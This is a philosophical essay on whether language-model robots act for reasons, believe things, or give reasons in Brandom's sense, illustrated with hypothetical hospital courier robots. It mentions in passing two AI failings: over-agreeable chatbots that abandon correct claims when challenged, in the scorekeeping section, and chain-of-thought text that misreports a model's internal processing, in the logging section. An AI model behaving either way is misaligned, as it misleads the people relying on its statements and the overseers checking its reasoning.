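The claim that the sentence "someone was in the way" states a reason is fairly modest. It requires only that the sentence present a consideration that could count in favour of stopping, and in English it does. I think the externalists and Grindrod have the stronger argument, so the sentence can present such a consideration even when robot B produces it in an empty corridor, though the reason it states is then false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the bystander supplies the meaning, but even on their view she can take the sentence as a claim about the corridor and go and look.

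The claim that a robot means what it says goes further than the claim that its words have meaning. Most philosophers who defend the meaning of models' words avoid making this further claim. Koch sets aside what a model might intend to refer to, and Stone and Stojnić decline to say whether a chatbot means anything by its sentences.

In an old example of Searle's that Koch repeats, Italian troops capture an American soldier, who tries to convince them he is German by reciting the only German he knows, a line of poetry. The line asks whether the listener knows the land where the lemon trees bloom, but the soldier doesn't know what it means and isn't asking about lemon trees.

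Robot B may have less claim to mean its sentence than the soldier has to mean his, because the soldier is at least trying to communicate something. On Paul Grice's influential 1957 account, a speaker means something when she intends to affect her hearers partly through their recognising that intention. On this account, for robot D to mean that someone was in the way, it would have to want the bystander to believe it.

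## Whether a machine has beliefs and aims that could be its reasons

Wants matter both to meaning what one says and to acting for a reason. On the best-known theory of action, robot D must want something in order to stop for a reason. Philosophers call wants, beliefs and intentions propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards some claim or outcome. The courier can believe that the corridor is clear, want it to be clear, or merely suppose that it is.

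### Davidson's belief and desire

In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson describes the "primary reason" for an act as a pair of states, a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. The attitude may be anything from an urge to a sense of duty. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. The courier brakes because she wants to avoid hitting anyone and believes that braking will do that.

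The belief and aim together justify the act, at least in the thin sense of showing what the agent saw in it. They also cause the act, and for Davidson this distinguishes them from the other reasons the agent had. He uses "reason" for these two states rather than for what the agent believed. The two usages are compatible, because the man's being in front of the trolley is the courier's reason for braking only if her belief that he was there helped cause her to brake.

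Many of Davidson's contemporaries believed that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites a cause of the kneeling. One of their arguments, the "logical connection" argument (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*), was that a cause must be distinct from its effect, but we can't describe a desire to flip a switch without mentioning the flipping. Davidson answered that two things can be cause and effect even if their descriptions are linked. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the cause, such as a dropped match, and the fire are still two events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the causal view remains dominant, though some philosophers think that acting with an aim involves more than causation.

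Davidson himself raised a problem for it in a 1973 essay. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused what they would justify, but he didn't let go for a reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

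Something similar could happen to robot D. Suppose its context contains an instruction not to hit people and the reading "person detected". The model begins a very long chain of thought about the person, the processor overheats, and a safety circuit cuts the motors. The reading and the instruction cause the robot to stop, but it doesn't stop in light of them.

Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an act. A common suggestion is that the attitudes must keep guiding the act, so that the agent would have acted differently if the situation had changed. This matters for experiments on models. If researchers suppress a feature for "person ahead" and the robot no longer stops, they have shown that the feature helped cause the stop. But they would get the same result in the overheating case, so they also need to show how the feature led to the command.

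### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that". It does apply if she answers "for no particular reason", since she accepts the question even though she has no reason to give. Some true answers give only a cause. If a woman knocks over a cup because a face at the window made her jump, she can say what caused it, but she had no reason for knocking it over.

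Anscombe's main example is a man working a pump. He moves the handle to pump water, pumps the water to fill a house's tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is doing, and each thing described is a means to the next. If the pump also clicks out a rhythm that he hasn't noticed, he isn't making the rhythm intentionally, even though he makes it with the same movements. Anscombe looks for this order of means and ends, whereas Davidson looks for a pair of mental causes. She also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, which would be a demanding requirement for a machine.

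Robot C has something like half of Davidson's pair. Its person variable changes when someone appears, which is a little like believing that someone is there. But nothing in C represents the outcome of not hitting people. Its builders wanted that outcome and wrote the program to achieve it. C's explanation is therefore rather like that of the woman who jumped. It correctly names a trigger, but if the bystander asks what stopping was for, C has no answer, and its program contains no aim for stopping.

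Robot D has a candidate belief and a candidate aim, since its context holds the sensor reading and an instruction such as "take the samples to Ward 4 and don't hit anyone". It can also answer a series of Anscombe's questions by saying that it stopped to let the man pass, and that it let him pass so as not to hurt him. But robot B could produce the same answers about a stop it knew nothing about. Anscombe's question has to apply to what the robot did, so the order of means and ends has to show in its conduct, for example in whether D goes round the man if there is room on the left, sets off again once he has moved, and reverses if he is stumbling towards it.

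### The intentional stance

Some philosophers hold that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than showing patterns of conduct like these. Dennett described a way of predicting what a thing will do, which he called the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. Then we predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. People do this casually with machines. One of Shanahan's examples is "My phone thinks we're in the car park", which people say without taking it very seriously.

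Interpretivists such as Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by ascribing them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, which defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

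A thermostat is the usual test case. If we treat it as believing that the room is at 60 degrees and wanting it to be at 70, we will correctly predict that it turns on the heating. Dennett was willing to count it as a believer of the simplest sort. But anyone who knows about the switch inside can make the same prediction without mentioning beliefs. The thermostat also has only one means to its end. If someone opens a window, it will keep the heating on but do nothing to get the window closed.

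Robot A is a weaker candidate for having beliefs and aims than the thermostat, because the thermostat's state varies with the temperature, while nothing in robot A varies with what its sentence is about. If we treat robot A as an agent that wants people to know why it has stopped, we will wrongly predict that it mentions the battery when the battery is flat. If we suppose instead that it wants to say one particular sentence at every stop, we will predict its behaviour perfectly, but only because we have redescribed the switch.

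The method may be useful for robot D. If D goes round the man, waits for a slow patient and takes the lift when a door is locked, we can predict all of this by assuming that it wants to reach Ward 4 without hitting anyone. Nobody could make the same predictions by working through the model's billions of parameters. An interpretivist who found such a pattern would say that D has beliefs and aims, and that someone being in the way could be its reason for stopping.

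Block's lookup table is a problem for this view. The table behaves as if it had beliefs about sonnets, so an interpretivist who considers only behaviour has to say that it has them. In the 1970s Davidson and David Lewis proposed rival versions of the interpreter's task. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025), Davidson let the interpreter use only a person's behaviour, whereas Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain. An interpreter who follows Lewis can look inside the table and decline to attribute any beliefs or aims to it.

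### Representationalism and the evidence from inside models

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske go further and say that a belief is an inner state. To believe that someone is in the way, a system must have a state that represents someone's being in the way, and that state must play the right part in producing its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on representation from the main theories and argue that language models meet each of them:

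- The state carries information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-2 models and could read off roughly where places are and when events happened.
- The state helps to cause what the system does. After "I ate these", a model should expect "apples". Researchers can alter its representation of "these" from plural to singular and check whether "apple" becomes more likely.
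- The system reasons with such states in familiar ways. Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 stories about objects such as a bundle of cloth on a stick and asked whether they were mops. Like people, GPT-4 cared more about what an object was like and how someone used it than about why someone had made it.
- The relations between the states mirror the relations between the things they represent, as on a map. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3, which had learned only from text, how some names for reds match numerical colour codes. It could then match codes with names for blues.
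- A process of selection shaped the states. Toads evolved cells that respond to small, dark, moving things because those cells helped toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps the parameter settings that reduce a model's errors.

The evidence for the second condition is the strongest because it comes from experiments that intervene on the models, such as those on Othello and rhyme. The case for the fifth rests on an analogy between training and natural selection. The two differ in that mutations are random, while training adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces error, but Goldstein and Levinstein reasonably reply that either process can give a state a function. The case for the third is the weakest. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules, and models that have learned "A is B" sometimes fail to conclude that B is A. Goldstein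 and Levinstein accept that the conditions can be met to different degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

#### The sceptics' objections

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the objection that text-only models have no causal contact with the world. One of their replies is that one thing can represent another without being directly caused by it. A barometer reading indicates a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both.

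Other sceptics call models "stochastic parrots" and argue that, because they only learn to predict words, they have no need to represent anything else. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be the best way to predict the words, for instance in a physics textbook. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat the sceptics' objection as another instance of the Redescription Fallacy, and point out that these sceptics also ignore later training, which rewards things besides prediction.

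Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that models merely memorise by citing an experiment on a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small network at first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method, which amounts to adding angles around a circle, and then dropped the memorised answers.

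A further objection comes from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that anyone who can't change a belief in response to strong evidence doesn't really have it. Although a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, its internal activity changes with its context, so robot D can revise its picture of the corridor when it reads "path clear" after "person detected". The revision won't outlast the session, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too, so losing the revision doesn't show that there was no belief.

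These replies seem good enough to show that models can represent the world, but that doesn't mean they believe anything about it. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete claim could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. Robot D might have an active feature for "person ahead" because it takes someone to be there, or because it is working out what it would do if someone were. A representationalist therefore needs to find what separates the claims a model accepts as true from those it merely entertains. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers disagree about whether anyone has found it.

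#### From representing to acting

Nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires dispositions to act, and here Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident. They don't think it matters that most models only produce text, because we would readily credit a person who lived entirely through text with beliefs and desires, and because some models control robotic arms. Their best evidence comes from coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test the code, and change the plan when a test fails.

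But they see three complications. A user sets the agent's goal, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and several influences shape what the agent does, including its original training, later training and instructions, with no clear order of priority. The last seems the most serious. The courier has goals even though her employer sets them, and a man with severe amnesia still wants his lunch. But if an apparent aim is really a patchwork of tendencies that different prompts bring out, there may be no single thing the agent is trying to do.

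Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but that it is an open question whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. They expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretivists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. That may be too hopeful, since researchers could know every number in a network without knowing which ones amount to a desire.

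### Shanahan's caution

Shanahan warns against loose talk of what models believe. He separates the bare language model from the larger system around it. He accepts that the bare model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda. On his view, something has beliefs about our world, in the full sense, only if it can update them in light of evidence from that world.

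Some readers took Shanahan to be saying that a machine built on next-token prediction could never believe anything. Shanahan (2024) denies this in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. Following Wittgenstein, he asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not what belief ultimately is. He thinks the word originally applies to situations in which someone goes to find something out and then changes what she says and does. A person asked whether a pot of water is full can walk over and look. A simple chatbot can't, but a system that takes in images is closer to that situation, and one that also moves a camera around is closer still.

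By this standard, "believes" suits robot D much better than robot B. But Shanahan was cautious even about robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model suggested useful steps for clearing up a spill, such as finding a sponge, while a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. Shanahan accepted that a user could say such a robot knew there was a cup to hand, but thought a wise engineer might hesitate if asked whether it really understood the situation. He was writing in 2022 about a robot that could perform only a few actions, and his reasoning implies that engineers should hesitate less as robots become able to do and find out more.

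### Role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character who has beliefs and wants, rather than as having them itself. Given a hidden opening that describes a helpful assistant, the model continues the script as such a character would. If its training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may say that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe this apparent honest mistake as the model playing a knowledgeable person from 2018.

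They compare the chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor with a settled part. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may pick nothing and just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object, but if the player has it generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They conclude that it never had one in mind. In the same way, they say, the model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one.

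If the same is true of reasons, robot D might give one reason for stopping and then, when someone regenerates the answer, another that fits equally well. But the stop, unlike the choice of object in the game, has already happened, so its cause is fixed even if the explanation isn't. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a chatbot could easily write down its object in a hidden monologue before the game starts. Robot D could similarly settle on a reason in a chain of thought before it acts.

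The role-play account still has support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a system's dialogue as pretend play rather than as the expression of an inner self. The account works less well for a machine that acts. Nobody dies when an actor playing a murderer stabs someone on stage, but when robot D plays a careful porter and stops, the man in front of it really is safe. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play affects the world, the difference between pretending to act for oneself and doing so starts to look "a little moot". They were also writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained to be assistants, and that training may make one character much more fixed than the others.

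### Whose reasons they would be

An actor has his own reasons for what he does on stage, such as wanting to be paid, as well as the reasons that belong to his part. If robot D is playing a part, then on Shanahan and colleagues' view there is no performer behind it with hidden reasons. They describe the underlying network as a simulator with no agency, beliefs or goals of its own. It can produce a kind character or a cruel one, and neither is its true voice.

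Their view seems right about goals, at least for a network before its later training, because the same parameters will produce behavior that serves opposite goals in different conversations. It is less obviously right about beliefs. Philosophers distinguish beliefs that are active now from those a person holds even when asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a network would hold lasting beliefs in its parameters and active ones in its current activity. The network could then supply robot D's beliefs about people and trolleys, even if it has no aims.

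The trained character is a better candidate for having aims. Developers train an assistant to be helpful and careful in every conversation, so its carefulness might explain its behavior across thousands of them, as a person's character explains what that person does. This explanation is stronger the more consistently the assistant stays careful when the prompt changes.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might instead have its own agent. A chatbot playing chess would aim to win and have no aims about poetry, while the same chatbot in another window might aim only to write a sonnet. For the stop in the corridor, an agent that lasts a single session may be enough, since the reading, the instruction and the command all occur within one context.

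Suppose, though, that the harness restarts robot D's session after the stop, and the bystander asks her question a minute later. The new session's only record of the stop is a log. If each session is a separate agent, the robot says "I stopped" about something another agent did. If the reasons belong to the character instead, the "I" is correct, but the robot still has to work out its reason from the log.

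### Whether models' preferences are stable

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change of wording changes what a model does, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Suppose robot D stops when its context contains "person detected" but keeps moving when the context contains "pedestrian present" instead. Then it isn't responding to the presence of a person, and explaining its stop with "because someone was in the way" credits it with a reason it doesn't have.

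Recent experiments on models' preferences have produced different results. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the larger models' choices better fitted a single ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested models on cultural values and found that the answers shifted markedly with the format of the questions. These results are compatible because answers can follow an orderly pattern on average while any one of them depends heavily on how the question is worded. But the single case matters for a robot in a corridor, which has to decide whether to stop for a particular person.

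Choosing between described outcomes also differs from acting. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) in which models played games for money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as responder if it had already played the proposer. This could be a sign of reasoning about the other player's position, or equally of the sensitivity to context that makes people doubt that models have stable aims.

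Goldstein and Levinstein offer two defences. The first is that each session has its own agent. Differences between sessions would then be harmless, but this doesn't help with a model that wavers within a single session. The second is that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied answers, so the model may be saying things it doesn't believe. That is possible, but almost any answer might please someone, so the explanation is too easy to adopt after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to predict which rewordings will change the model's behaviour and which won't.

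We can allow for cases between believing something and not believing it. A person may sincerely say that her colleagues are all equally clever, yet keep being surprised when one of them makes a good point. We don't have to say that she either believes this or doesn't. Chalmers applies this idea, which Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", to models whose verdicts depend on the prompt. A model that gives the same wrong answer however people ask, by contrast, seems to have a plain false belief.

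### Chalmers's proposal for a log of reasons

Chalmers wants researchers to build a system that reads a model's attitudes from its workings and writes them down as they change. He calls this thought logging. His own sample is about chess, but a log for robot D might look like this (the figures are invented):

- Goal: I reach Ward 4 without hitting anyone.
- Judgement (credence 0.95): Someone is in the way.
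- Judgement (credence 0.9): If I stop now, I won't hit them.
- Goal: I stop now.
- Action: I stop.

A credence is a degree of belief, so 0.95 means that the robot is nearly certain. The list alone doesn't show which entries led to which. Chalmers therefore proposes an extension, reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. A further extension, mechanism logging, would record which internal mechanisms were responsible. If the motors had died, the log would contain no goal of stopping, and a reader could see that the robot had given a reason for a decision it never made.

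To build such a log, researchers would need a theory of which internal states amount to which attitudes, and nobody has a complete one. Most theories look at what normally causes a state, what the state goes on to do, or both. Researchers would also need tools that can find attitudes nobody thought to look for, and Chalmers finds that each current method supplies only part of this:

- Causal tracing finds the parts of a network that matter most for a particular answer. Researchers have used it to edit a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised flying there to see it. But the method handles one fact at a time, and the edited model still failed to name the tower when asked about towers in Rome.
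- Probes can read whole claims from a network's activity, as they did with Othello. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) combined probes for names and countries to recover claims such as that Greg lives in Italy. Training a probe requires knowing which claims are true, which is easy in a small invented world and hard in a hospital.
- Sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that re-describe a model's activity as a short list of active features, can turn up concepts that nobody specified. One that researchers trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million possible features, with about 100 active at a time. But it mostly finds concepts, and a list containing "person", "stop" and "hit" doesn't say who might hit whom.
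- A chain of thought already comes in sentences and may even state goals, but it can misreport what happened inside the model and leave a great deal out.

Hardly any of this work deals with goals, which are half of what Davidson's account requires. Chalmers expects the project to take decades, though he thinks partial logs are possible sooner.

A reason log would also run into Davidson's problem. In the overheating case, the judgement that someone was ahead played a substantial part in stopping the robot. A log of every causal link would connect that judgement to the stop, so the judgement would look like a reason for it. The log would have to distinguish links in which one attitude supports another from links in which an attitude merely triggers something. Mechanism logging might help, because it would show that the stop came from the safety circuit and not from a command.

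### Whether any of this requires consciousness

Davidson's account of acting for a reason doesn't mention consciousness, so it requires consciousness only if beliefs and desires do. Anscombe requires agents to know what they are doing, and philosophers could disagree about whether a machine without experiences could know this in her sense.

Interpretivists do not require consciousness for belief, since beliefs and desires could best explain a system's behavior whether or not it felt anything. Representationalists who explain representation by information, causes, structure or selection do not require it either, because none of the five conditions mentions experience. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that some philosophers base representation on conscious experience. On such a view, as on Searle's, no evidence from probes would settle whether robot D believes anything.

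Shanahan treats consciousness as separate from belief and as a much harder case. His caution about the word "belief" concerns how a system deals with the world, so the word might apply to a robot even if nobody knew whether the robot had experiences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise warns against inferring consciousness from fluent speech, but leaves open whether a machine could be conscious.

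Chalmers distinguishes defining "generalized" attitudes that need no mind, such as a thermostat's goal of 70 degrees, from asking whether a system has beliefs and desires in the full mental sense. Researchers can log generalized attitudes without settling anything about consciousness. He thinks the dispute over whether machines have the full mental kind is partly verbal, because "belief" covers several different notions. A technician could learn from a log of generalized attitudes why robot D stopped, but not whether it had any experience of wanting to. Chalmers thinks that logging conscious states would require a scientific theory of how physical processes give rise to them.

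## Giving a reason as taking on a commitment

A technician might learn from a log of robot D's inner states why the robot stopped. But a nurse in the corridor wants to rely on the robot's explanation, ask how it knows, and complain if it was wrong. Some philosophers think that interactions like these make a sentence a reason, and that it is therefore a mistake to look for reasons inside the speaker.

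In 1956, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this view its best-known phrase, the "logical space of reasons", by which he meant the practice of justifying, and being able to justify, what one says. He argued that when we say somebody knows something, we are placing what she says in that space, not describing an episode in her head. He thought much the same about meaning. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, quotes his claim that words describe things, "rather than merely label" them, only because they place those things in a space of implications. For example, a "fragile" sticker describes a crate only to people who conclude that it might break if dropped.

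### The parrot that says "red"

Robert Brandom built a full theory of language on Sellars's idea. In one of his examples, a trainer has taught a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may pick out red things as reliably as a person does, but it doesn't treat "that's red" as following from "that's scarlet", as ruling out "that's green", or as implying that the thing has a colour. Brandom concludes that the parrot has no concept of red and responds to red things much as iron responds to damp by rusting.

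The parrot lacks a grasp of the sentence's inferential role. According to Brandom (2025), *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, the content of a sentence is the part it plays as a premise and a conclusion. To understand a claim, a speaker must know what follows from it, what would count as evidence for it, and what it is incompatible with. All of this depends on what else the speaker accepts. In Brandom's example, which Muhammad repeats in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, "it's red" is a reason to think a berry is ripe if it is a raspberry, but a reason to think it is unripe if it is a blackberry.

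Robot C is quite like the parrot, which responds to the world without making inferences. When its detector fires, robot C says "someone was in the way", but nothing in its program connects that sentence with "the way was not clear". Robot B is almost the reverse. It can explain that scarlet things are red and that a clear corridor has nobody blocking it, but nothing in the corridor affects what it says. It produces the sentences that someone who made those inferences would produce, and Brandom's followers disagree about whether that is enough to count as making them.

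### Keeping score in the corridor

Brandom describes a conversation as a game in which the players keep score. Someone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment to it, so she must answer for it if challenged. She may or may not have an entitlement to the claim, meaning the right to make it, and she can show that she does by giving a reason. Her assertion also permits others to repeat the claim and refer doubters back to her. In scorekeeping, each player tracks what the others have committed themselves to and which of those commitments they are entitled to.

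A speaker is committed to more than she has said. Brandom distinguishes the commitments she acknowledges from the ones that follow from these, whether or not she has noticed that they do.

Suppose robot D is carrying blood samples and has told Ward 4 that they are on the way. It meets a nurse and says, "The corridor is blocked, so I will take the lift." This sentence makes a claim about the corridor and announces a plan, and the word "so" presents the claim as a reason for the plan. The nurse replies that the lift is broken. Her score might look like this:

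| Commitment | Before she replies | If the robot accepts her claim |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor is blocked | Robot said so, and its camera entitles it to | Stands |
| The lift works | Robot never said so, but its plan assumes it | Robot must withdraw it |
| The robot will take the lift | Robot said so, and the two claims above support it | Robot must withdraw it |
| The samples will reach Ward 4 | Robot told the ward so | Stands, but the robot owes the ward another route or a warning |

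The robot could challenge the nurse's entitlement to her claim by replying that it came up in the lift two minutes ago. She would then have to back up the claim, perhaps by saying that an engineer has just shut the lift down.

The robot can get this wrong in several ways. If it thanks her and repeats that it will take the lift, it has been polite but hasn't changed the score. If it apologises and says that the corridor isn't blocked after all, it has withdrawn the wrong claim, because nothing about the lift bears on whether the corridor is blocked. This is a familiar fault in chatbots that training has made too agreeable. If it says it will use the ramp and then rolls towards the lift, its actions contradict what it said.

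The commitment also applies to the robot's later remarks. When a doctor asks it how soon the samples will arrive, its estimate mustn't assume that the lift works. It may now tell the doctor that the lift is broken, and if he asks how it knows, it can refer him to the nurse.

The nurse can keep this score without knowing anything about the robot's parameters, though a good score doesn't establish what moved the robot.

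### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

Critics of language models argue that a model can produce all the right words for giving reasons without actually giving any. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, presents and extends this argument from an earlier paper, which he cites only by title. The argument relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in a way that fits one.

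In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that". If his rule were whatever pattern his behaviour fits, 1004 couldn't be a mistake. Brandom calls the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly "regularism", and he rejects it because it cannot account for mistakes.

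If the pupil had to consult a rule written in his head at each step, he would need a second rule for applying the first correctly, a third for applying the second, and so on without end. Brandom avoids this regress by locating rules in a practice in which people treat one another's steps as correct or incorrect. The pupil is wrong to write 1004 because he is taking part in a practice where that counts as a mistake.

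The argument about language models, as Sambrotta presents it, then goes roughly as follows:

1. To understand a claim or to assert one, a speaker must be responsive to norms about what follows from what.
2. Language models respond only to statistical regularities in which tokens go with which.
3. Regularities, however intricate, never amount to norms.
4. So language models neither understand nor assert anything, and only simulate doing so.

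Anyone who accepts the lesson of the pupil has good reason to accept the third premise, but will find the second hard to defend. Nothing in the pupil's past behaviour or his brain makes 1004 wrong. Sambrotta himself insists in his 2023 paper that following a rule doesn't depend on what is inside the speaker, and he takes his title from Wittgenstein's remark that God, had he looked into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. If facts about what is inside a person can't place her in the space of reasons, then a model can't be excluded from it because of what is inside the model. A critic who follows Wittgenstein needs to argue from the model's place in our practice instead.

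### Whether correction in training is like a child's

Sambrotta's argument is based on how speakers learn. In his view, adults who correct a child's mistakes sort her sentences into good and bad, but they also take her to have committed herself to something and expect her to defend it or put it right. Developers correct models too, but he says the norms guiding this training remain "fundamentally statistical".

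Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out how training on human feedback works. People rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers use these rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. For any pair of answers, they adjust the reward model to reduce the quantity

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer that people preferred, r₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ is a function that converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt is the nurse's news about the lift. The preferred answer proposes another route, while the other thanks her and heads for the lift. If the reward model scores them 2 and 1, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the quantity is 0.31. If it scores them 1 and 2, the quantity is 1.31. Training lowers this quantity, which pushes the scores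 towards the order that people chose. The scores then serve as the ratings in reinforcement learning, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its earlier behaviour.

Sambrotta's description suits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, better than it suits this later stage. The people who rank the answers can mark one down because it ignores the broken lift. They are then judging a failure of inference, not which tokens usually go together. A statistical procedure does adjust the model's parameters to reflect their judgment, but a mother's correction also changes her child's brain through some physical process.

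The procedure above still differs from how children learn. A mother who says "No, that's a fox" is responding to the child about something the child has just claimed, whereas a rater compares two texts without addressing either to anyone. Children also learn to keep score themselves and soon notice their parents' mistakes, but in this procedure the reward model does all the assessing. Finally, children mind being wrong. Sambrotta argues in the 2023 paper that we can't hold today's machines responsible because they can't appreciate anything we do to them as punishment or reward.

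But some correction happens outside training. The nurse speaks to robot D about a claim it has just made, and the robot either adjusts its commitments or doesn't. This is much closer to the case of the mother and the fox than to a rater's work, although the robot may not retain the lesson after the session. It is also unclear why the way a speaker learned should determine what it is doing now. Sambrotta answers that practices of correction create the norms of a language. That may well be true, but English already has norms, and a newcomer only has to become subject to them.

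### One answer from Claude under challenge

Muhammad tested whether a model adjusts its commitments properly. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet, "Should governments ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends?" He treated the reply as a set of commitments: that adults should be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions give some isolated people "genuine comfort", and that they also carry risks, such as dependency and loss of privacy. Claude concluded that governments should regulate these products but that a ban would be disproportionate.

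Muhammad challenged this in two ways. First, he asked Claude to reconsider the question in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude granted that these were serious concerns that strengthened the case for regulation, but it kept its view of bans, pointing out that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, an appeal to free choice can no longer support Claude's view as it did in the first answer. Claude neither revised that appeal nor explained why such exploitation calls only for regulation.

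Then he told Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and said its opposition to bans would "substantially weaken" if the data showed severe and widespread harm without offsetting benefits. But it never said its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude is better at describing how a rational speaker would revise its commitments than at revising its own.

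His first objection seems fair, though many newspaper columnists would fail the same test. The second is doubtful, because Muhammad stipulated the finding. A speaker isn't entitled to commit itself to results it has no reason to believe, so "if the data showed" was arguably the correct reply. The finding also contradicts the claim about comfort less plainly than he and Claude suppose, because a product can comfort some lonely people and still leave its users worse off on average.

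Muhammad acknowledges that his standard is strict and that three prompts are a narrow test. He also had no human answers to compare with Claude's. A case like the broken lift would be a better test, because the new information can be true, the speaker can check it, and observers can see whether the speaker changes its route as well as its words.

### Understanding without sentience, and who grants the standing

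Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness animals show in finding their way about, from sapience, the understanding of concepts. Many people assume that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites a 2026 paper by Simonelli, *Sapience without sentience*, as an example of the opposing view. An inferentialist can easily argue for that view, because if understanding "red" means mastering the inferences that involve it, a being that has never seen or felt anything might understand the word. A person blind from birth knows that scarlet things are red and that red things aren't green, and people generally accept that she has the concept.

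The comparison is limited because a blind person belongs to a community in which others can see, and she can ask them. Someone must be able to tell red things by sight, or claims about colour would have no evidence behind them. Robot B could in principle rely on other people in the same way, but in the empty corridor it doesn't ask anyone. Sambrotta replies to the proposal that models lack both sentience and any position in which they are accountable for what they claim.

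Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's theory suits language models well because it explains meaning through inference and doesn't start from what is in a speaker's mind. We can therefore apply it without first settling whether models have intentions. They also propose a consensus theory of truth for models, in which human feedback helps supply the agreement. But consensus among raters is a poor standard for what robot D says, because none of the raters has seen the lift. Arai and Tsugawa describe models as working without representations of an external world, which is hard to reconcile with the representation of the board that researchers found inside Othello-GPT. An inferentialist doesn't need that claim, because Brandom's theory is about what gives sentences their content and can allow that speakers represent the world internally.

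Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also uses Brandom to argue that AI systems can belong in the space of reasons. He holds that the complexity of neural networks is no obstacle, and that a system belongs if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Sambrotta could accept that condition, but they disagree over whether a system that answers challenges appropriately is thereby playing the game.

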